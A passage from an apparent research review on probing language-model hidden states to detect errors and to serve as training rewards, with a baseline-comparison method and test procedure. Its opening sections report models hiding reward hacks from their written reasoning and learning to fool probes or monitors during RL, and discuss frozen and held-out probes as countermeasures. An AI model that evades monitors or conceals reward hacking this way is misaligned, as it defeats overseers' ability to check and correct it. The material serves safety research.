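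Language models can also learn to mislead an auxiliary network during training, as *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found with some simple probes. Written reasoning has a similar weakness. In a small Google training run that put pressure on it, the share of reward hacks (exploits of the scoring) that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage from Google's October 2026 safety report that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

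If a probe reads the hidden states of the model being trained, the model can raise its score by changing those states while writing the same words. Having the probe read a frozen copy prevents this, because the same text then always gets the same score and the model has to change what it writes to raise it. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to write practice tasks, uses a frozen copy for this reason. Its experiments also showed that even an accurate probe gives the model almost nothing to learn from if it scores everything the model currently writes nearly the same.

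Even with the probes on a frozen copy, the model in training can still write text that misleads the copy, such as a false correction that sounds plausible. In *Features as Rewards*, the share of repairs that Gemini judged successful rose during training, which suggests that misleading the copy wasn't the main effect. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probe, but accept that more training could change this. Their main results don't include a run with the reward probes on the model in training, so they don't show how much the frozen copy contributed.

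Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a similar argument in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Training usually takes the easiest route, so a probe only has to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn. Nanda is more worried about retraining the probe at intervals, for example every 100 steps. Retraining would probably make the reward more effective, but each new probe also puts pressure on the model to become unreadable to the next one. One commenter replies that if a new probe can still read the changed hidden states, the next round needn't be any riskier. Nanda answers that the pressure adds up over the rounds.

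**Holding some probes back.** An operator can use one probe for the reward and others only for checking. The localisation and classification probes in *Features as Rewards* are a partial example. Their scores never entered the reward, and most of their flags on the trained model were still correct. But they were trained on the same model's answers and the same grader's labels as the reward probes, so they weren't a very independent check.

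A commenter on Nanda's post doubts that any probe can be independent enough. The commenter argues that one can still check a model's hidden states after training on its behaviour, but if training acts on the hidden states and the warning signs disappear, the model may have learned to hide them, and there is nothing deeper to check. Nanda replies that hidden states can be tested in many ways, so training against a linear probe might leave nonlinear probes, or probes for other concepts, intact. The post lists this as an open question, along with whether a new probe would work after training against a frozen one.

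A commenter on the post points out that a traditional reward model is a kind of probe, since it is a language model with a linear layer on its final hidden state, and that using reward models in training hasn't obviously ruined other ways of reading models. This is weak evidence about middle layers, and weaker still about probes for deception.

**Using independent labels.** The most direct check measures the property itself. In the robot experiment, counting completed tasks exposed the failure at once. For factual answers, it means checking claims with a method that had no part in the reward. *Features as Rewards* comes close, since Gemini checked the final answers on the web, but Gemini's verdicts had also trained the probes. If Gemini tends to reject true but obscure claims, the probes would learn to do the same, the model would learn to avoid such claims, and this would raise the evaluation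 score. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by auditing the labels by hand. Human fact-checkers, or a different model with different sources, would provide a stronger test, and would need to check only a sample of the final answers, not every output during training.

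## Testing whether hidden states add information

A probe can have a high AUROC without detecting anything that the text doesn't already reveal. Language models make errors more often in long proofs than in short ones, and more often on questions about obscure people than on questions about famous ones. Hidden states encode the length of the question and the name of the person, so a probe can predict many errors from the question alone.

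Strictly speaking, hidden states never contain more information than the text and the model's weights together, because a frozen model computes them from the text by a fixed procedure. In practice, they add information if they improve on a predictor that reads the text without having those weights, so the result depends on how good that predictor is.

### Measuring the gain

The gain from hidden states is the difference between two AUROCs:

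gain = AUROC(baseline + hidden states) − AUROC(baseline)

Suppose a model answers 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and gets 45 of the easy ones and 15 of the hard ones right. The baseline scores each answer only by whether the question is easy or hard. Probe A detects whether the question is easy or hard from hidden states. Probe B can't detect difficulty, but it flags 40% of the wrong answers in each group and none of the right ones.

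| Predictor | AUROC alone | AUROC with the baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.81 | – | – |
| Probe A | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Probe B | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.08 |

Probe A has the higher AUROC but adds no information, because it repeats what the baseline already contains. Probe B has a lower AUROC than the baseline but improves it when the two are combined. Subtracting the baseline's AUROC from the probe's would therefore also be misleading, since it gives Probe B a score of −0.11.

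The gain also depends on what the baseline leaves out. If it leaves out token probabilities, for instance, much of a probe's success can come from recovering them. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for the model's output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the raw probe signal across 14 models.

### A baseline with five kinds of information

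In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang measured the gain over an unusually complete baseline. It has five blocks:

1. The answer's identity, meaning the option letter or catalogue number that the model gave.
2. Its surface form, such as its length and format.
3. Its text.
4. Signals from generation, including token probabilities, entropy and agreement between samples.
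5. The prompt.

They fitted a logistic regression to each block, then a second one to the five resulting scores. For the comparison, they gave the second regression a sixth score, from a probe on hidden states at 70% of the model's depth, and kept everything else the same.

Both tasks came from cybersecurity. In the recall task, the model read the description of an attack technique or software weakness and wrote its number in a public catalogue. An answer was wrong if it contained a number that doesn't exist, so a real number for the wrong technique still counted as correct. The other task was multiple choice. The AUROCs for detecting errors were:

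| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |

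The probe did best on the recall task but added least to the baseline there. Qwen's baseline had an AUROC of 0.9826 using the catalogue number alone, which left little room for improvement. The baseline scored this high partly because the same invented numbers could occur in both training and test answers, so a predictor could memorise them. The results don't show how well the baseline or the probe would do on numbers that weren't in the training answers.

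A better probe increased the gain only slightly. Li, Ma and Wang rewrote each number as a statement that it exists in the catalogue, and trained the probe on the hidden states of those statements. The probe's own AUROC rose from 0.9438 to 0.9780, while the gain rose from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

On multiple choice, part of Llama's gain came from leaving its explanations out of the baseline, which contained only the text of the chosen option. Llama's explanations had a median length of 886 characters, whereas Qwen usually answered with a single letter. Adding the full response raised Llama's baseline to 0.7689 and reduced its gain to 0.0387, with an interval of 0.0264 to 0.0515. Qwen's gain hardly changed, at 0.0277.

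With this fuller baseline, the gains on the two tasks are more similar than they first appear. AUROC is the share of right/wrong answer pairs ranked in the correct order, so 1 − AUROC is the share ranked in the wrong order. Adding hidden states reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs by 14% for both models in recall, and by 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama in multiple choice. How useful that reduction is depends on how many errors remain.

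Removing the fourth block shows that a weak baseline can make a probe look more useful than it is. Without token probabilities and sample agreement, Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell to 0.5684, and the gain from adding the probe rose to 0.257, about nine times its original size. But the combined detector scored 0.8251, lower than before.

A test can also underestimate the gain from hidden states. When the researchers replaced the logistic regression on Qwen's hidden states with an MLP, the multiple-choice gain fell to 0.0045, and its interval included zero. One network's failure to show a clear gain is therefore poor evidence that hidden states add no information.

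### Reading correctness early in the reasoning

A baseline has less information before the model finishes its answer, so hidden states might add more then. Kirin tested this on Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. The task was to decide whether a statement followed from a few facts and rules.

An earlier test read everything up to the line with the final answer. In one set, however, 56% of the readable answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe may simply have been checking it. Kirin therefore read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and left out answers that had already reached a conclusion. That left 412 test answers, 45 of them wrong:

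| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the 48 tokens | 0.515 |
| Word-frequency classifier on the prompt and the 48 tokens | 0.641 |
| Length of the proof and of the prompt | 0.686 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on the prompt and the 48 tokens | 0.770 |

The probe clearly outperformed the methods in the first two rows, but DeBERTa (last row), a small language model trained here to classify the text, did just as well without Ouro's hidden states. The text classifiers' results varied widely, though. A second one, based on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, reached only 0.552. DeBERTa fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each answer by the first final answer it contained instead of the last, while the probe scored 0.777 under that rule.

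Kirin then wrote 1,164 harder questions and chose the analysis before generating any data. Adding the hidden states to a baseline that used only log-probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.153. When the baseline also included six facts about the question, such as the length of the proof, its AUROC was 0.681, and adding the hidden states raised it to 0.734. The interval for this gain of 0.053 ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the gain could be zero or quite useful. Only 59 of the 735 answers in this test were wrong, and halving the width of the interval would take about four times as much data.

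Comparing answers to the same question removes question difficulty as a factor. In 73 pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the probe gave the right answer the higher score 74% of the time, and the baseline did so 52% of the time. But a word-frequency classifier did so 75% of the time, so this signal was also present in the text.

The signal also seems to be about timing. In most of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion first. The probe was right in 76% of those cases and in 52% of the others. It may have been detecting that the model was about to answer too soon, which is useful but narrower than detecting an error. The same comparison was inconclusive on school mathematics (53%) and on another version of the model (57%).

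Once the model had finished four answers to each question, Kirin added their length, probability and agreement to the baseline. With these in the baseline, the early probe made no measurable difference to decisions about when to abstain, though it is available sooner.

### Small models and prompt-only baselines

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tests whether probes on the last prompt token do better than the question itself. Its author, Vladimir Kazei, trained four baselines that use only the question. They range from a word-frequency classifier to one that also gets the subject area and a human label for expected difficulty. The figures below are percentage points of accuracy by which the probe beat the best baseline:

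| Model | Questions | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Kazei's own set, 784 questions | 2.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | the same, events before the training cutoff | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | the same, obscure facts only | −2.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | PopQA | 4.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | TriviaQA | 9.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | PopQA | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 24.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 21.3 |

The finding that correctness gains about 3 points or less comes from the first three rows, which cover one small model. The probe's lead on Llama 3.2 3B was far larger, and model size doesn't explain this, because Qwen3 4B is bigger. The probe also wasn't mainly detecting that Llama was about to refuse, because its lead was still 20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA with refusals excluded.

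Kazei suggests that the difference comes from a stage in Llama 3's training that taught it to decline questions it tended to get wrong. This is plausible, but the model families differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet varied that stage while keeping the rest of the training the same.

Kazei compared the probe with the baselines instead of combining them, so these leads are not gains. As with Probe B, a small or negative lead doesn't rule out a useful gain. Kazei's baselines are also weaker than Li, Ma and Wang's, because they include neither the answer nor its token probabilities. Adding these could greatly reduce Llama's 25-point lead. The comparison also slightly favours the probe, because its score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of only four.

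### A vector tested against a weak baseline

Armstrong and colleagues fitted each of their correctness vectors to 50 questions. The vectors beat the model's own log-probabilities by up to 32 percentage points on knowledge questions and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. These leads are large partly because the baseline was weak.

The baseline scored each option by the average log-probability of its words after the question, without showing the model the other options. Llama 3.1 8B got only 46% of the ARC-Challenge science questions right this way. A more demanding test would show the model all the options, labeled with letters, and read the probabilities of the letters. Kadavath and colleagues found these probabilities to be well calibrated in their largest models. Beating this baseline shows that hidden states improve on one way of reading the output, but not that they contain more information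 than the output does.

Armstrong and colleagues also claim that different kinds of question have nearly independent correctness directions, but their results don't fully support this. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the vectors for ARC-Challenge and biology questions had a cosine similarity below 0.16, which would normally suggest they are nearly unrelated. Yet the ARC vector raised accuracy on biology questions by 20.4 points, while the biology vector didn't raise it. The biology vector came from very few examples, so the low similarity may reflect a poor estimate rather than a separate direction.

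The ARC vector did not help choose among answers that the model had written itself. The researchers had the model generate five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the vector to pick one. Its choice was right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's most probable answer and 46.7% for choosing a correct answer whenever there was one. They attribute this result to the difference in format between short options and full sentences.

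### Transfer across tasks and languages

A probe that has learned something general about correctness should still work on new kinds of question. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* that their error detectors transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, and took this as evidence against a universal truthfulness signal. Armstrong and colleagues' ARC vector fits that pattern. It helped on other factual questions for two of the three models tested, but on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most natural continuation of a text, it did 11 to 27 points worse than log-probability. On TruthfulQA it gained only 5 to 13 points.

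Transfer also varies between models. Kazei trained probes on each of three sets of questions, applied them unchanged to the other two, and compared them with a baseline of always guessing the more common class. Llama 3.2 3B's probes beat the baseline by an average of 18.9 points on their own sets and 15.2 points on the others. The probes for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 1.7B did worse than the baseline on new sets, much like the sidecar that fell to chance on new cooking prompts.

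Languages are an easier test in one way, because the task stays the same. Kyriakou and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3 8B's answers to French questions and tested it on the same kind of questions in other languages. These are some of the results at the last token of the answer:

| Test language | AUROC | Shortfall from a probe trained on that language | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | – | 0.12 |
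| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

Ranking transferred almost perfectly to Spanish, the closest relative of French, and less well to the other two languages. Calibration got worse in all three. Kyriakou and colleagues suggest that calibration depends more on the model's accuracy in each language. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3 8B answered 18% of the questions correctly in both French and Spanish. An operator who wants probabilities would need some labelled answers in each language, even where the ranking transfers.

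Comparing the baseline with the combined predictor on the new data, leaving both unchanged, tests whether hidden states add information there. How well the probe transfers isn't enough to show this. The datasets are translations of the same questions, and a question about an obscure person is likely to be hard in any language, so a probe that detects only difficulty could transfer well. A probe that transfers poorly could still improve on the baseline, which may also fail on the new questions.

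### The observer control

Even when a probe far outperforms a text classifier, the reason may be that the classifier misses information in the text. In *Grounding Probes*, for example, the probe reads the hidden states of an "observer", a separate model that receives the passage, the question and the finished answer but didn't help write the answer. The task was to detect claims that the passage didn't support, and the test set had 2,700 answers from six language models.

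A detector that marks unsupported phrases in the text had an AUROC of 0.864. Averaging its score with the observer probe's raised this to 0.924. By the definition above, hidden states added 0.060, but they came from a model whose only input was the text. A gain of this size from the generating model's hidden states would therefore not show that they contained information missing from the text.

In an observer control, a second model reads the same text, and a probe on its hidden states predicts whether the first model was right. If this probe does as well as one on the first model's own hidden states, the signal doesn't depend on access to the model that produced the answer. *Grounding Probes* doesn't include a comparison with the generators' own hidden states, so it can't show whether those would have added information.

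Probing an observer's hidden states also worked much better than asking it for a verdict. The four observers had AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.73 when prompted and 0.88 to 0.89 when probed. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on 15,090 labelled answers, while the prompt included none.

The method comes from *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025). *Do transformers notice their own mistakes?* (Jayasekara, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), a summary of that work, reports F1 scores of up to 0.99 for detecting unsupported sentences in news summaries. On short stories that end in a contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut, the largest observer reached 0.84. Observers have an advantage in tasks like these because all the evidence is in the text. When a model answers from memory, whether the answer is correct depends on what that particular model has learned, so its own hidden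 states are more likely to add information.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own hidden states predict its correctness better than other models' hidden states do. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each model, they trained one probe on its own hidden states and others on the other models' hidden states, all to predict whether that model would answer correctly. They gave the models only the question. On ordinary test sets, the probe trained on a model's own hidden states had little or no advantage on factual questions and none in mathematics.

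This could be because the models tend to succeed on the same questions. Any two of them were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe on Gemma can predict Llama's success fairly well by predicting Gemma's. To remove this shortcut, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes, without retraining, only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own probe had an advantage of about 5% in all nine combinations of model and dataset. It still had no advantage in mathematics.

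The factual advantage grew with depth in the network, which fits the paper's explanation that it comes from each model's own memory retrieval. But its size is hard to interpret. Because of how these questions were selected, whatever the other model's hidden states indicate about that model's own success misleads the external probe. Some of the 5% may therefore come from the external probe doing worse rather than the internal one doing better. That could still only happen if hidden states contain information specific to the model that produced them, so the result is good evidence that such information exists. But it doesn't show how much the information would help an operator on ordinary questions, where the advantage was small or absent.

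A similar control exists for models trained to predict their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. In each case, the model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the one trained on its own.

An observer much stronger than the first model may know the answer itself and grade the response against it, which reveals little about the first model's hidden states. That is probably what happened when Tan and colleagues paired a 7-billion-parameter model with one ten times larger and found that the best combination left out the smaller model. An observer of similar size is a fairer control. For an operator who only wants to catch errors, though, the stronger observer may be the better detector, but it requires running a second model.

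### A test procedure

These steps test a confidence probe, and most of them apply to source and consistency probes too.

1. Decide when the system will use the signal, and keep anything that comes later out of both the probe and the baseline. Then check that the labels measure correctness. In one of Kirin's mathematics tests, only 61% of answers counted as correct under a limit of 224 tokens. Under a limit of 448 tokens, 94% of the readable answers were correct.
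2. Put all answers to the same question in the same part of the data, and set aside a second test set from a different source.
3. Build the baseline from everything available at that moment: the question and its difficulty, the text so far, the token probabilities and, if the system samples several answers, their agreement. Include a fine-tuned text classifier. For a source signal, also include whether the answer appears in the prompt, since the decoy test exposed that shortcut.
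4. Compare the combined baseline with each of its parts. One of Li, Ma and Wang's combined baselines scored 0.0059 below its own generation signals, so the gain over those signals alone was about 0.023, not 0.029.
5. Add the probe's score as one more input and change nothing else. Kirin at first compressed 24,576 hidden-state values together with a handful of surface features. The surface features ended up with 0.011% of the weight, so the "combined" predictor was really just the probe. Try at least two simple networks, and choose between them on validation questions.
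6. Report the AUROC of the baseline, of the hidden states alone and of both together, with an interval for the gain that comes from resampling whole questions. If the interval includes both zero and a gain worth having, collect more wrong answers before drawing a conclusion.
7. Compare right and wrong answers to the same question, to see how much of the gain is due to difficulty.
8. Add the hidden states of a second model of similar size to the baseline and measure the gain again. If it disappears, the first model's hidden states offered nothing that the second model's couldn't supply.
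9. Apply the baseline and the combined predictor, both unchanged, to the second test set.
10. Work out what the gain is worth at the coverage the system needs. When Kirin's model answered only the 70% of logic questions with the highest scores, 88.4% of its answers were correct if surface features did the scoring, and 92.6% if the probe did. That probe read the text up to the final-answer line, so a system could use it to withhold an answer but not to save the cost of generating one.
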